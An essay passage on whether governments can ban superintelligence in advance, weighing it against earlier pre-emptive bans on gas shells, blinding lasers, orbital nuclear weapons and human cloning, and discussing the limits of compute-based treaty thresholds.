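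Governments can sometimes sensibly regulate a technology before anyone has built it. They renounced gas shells in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used either widely. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, where none had been stationed. The closest parallel is human cloning. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Less than a year later, European governments opened for signature a binding protocol banning human cloning, which nobody had done.

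States gave up little by agreeing to these bans, however. No government expected to win a war or transform its economy by cloning people, and armies in the trenches abandoned the ban on gas shells once they thought gas might help them. States that expect superintelligence to make them dominant would be giving up much more.

The cloning case also partly supports the objection. When the United Nations tried to negotiate a worldwide treaty, nearly every government wanted to forbid the birth of cloned babies. But they split over whether to forbid cloning embryos for research as well, because that work had uses some countries wanted to keep, even though it could also lead to cloned babies. In 2005 they settled for a declaration with no legal force.

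Superintelligence is harder to define than a cloned baby. Nobody can test whether a system exceeds human ability until somebody has trained it, which would be too late for a ban on building it. A treaty would therefore have to restrict earlier steps, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does by limiting computing power for training. Such a limit would forbid many harmless systems and could miss a dangerous one that needed little computing power. Miotti expects that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He offers this as a reason to hurry, but it also means that even if governments agreed on a limit tomorrow, they might soon have to replace it.
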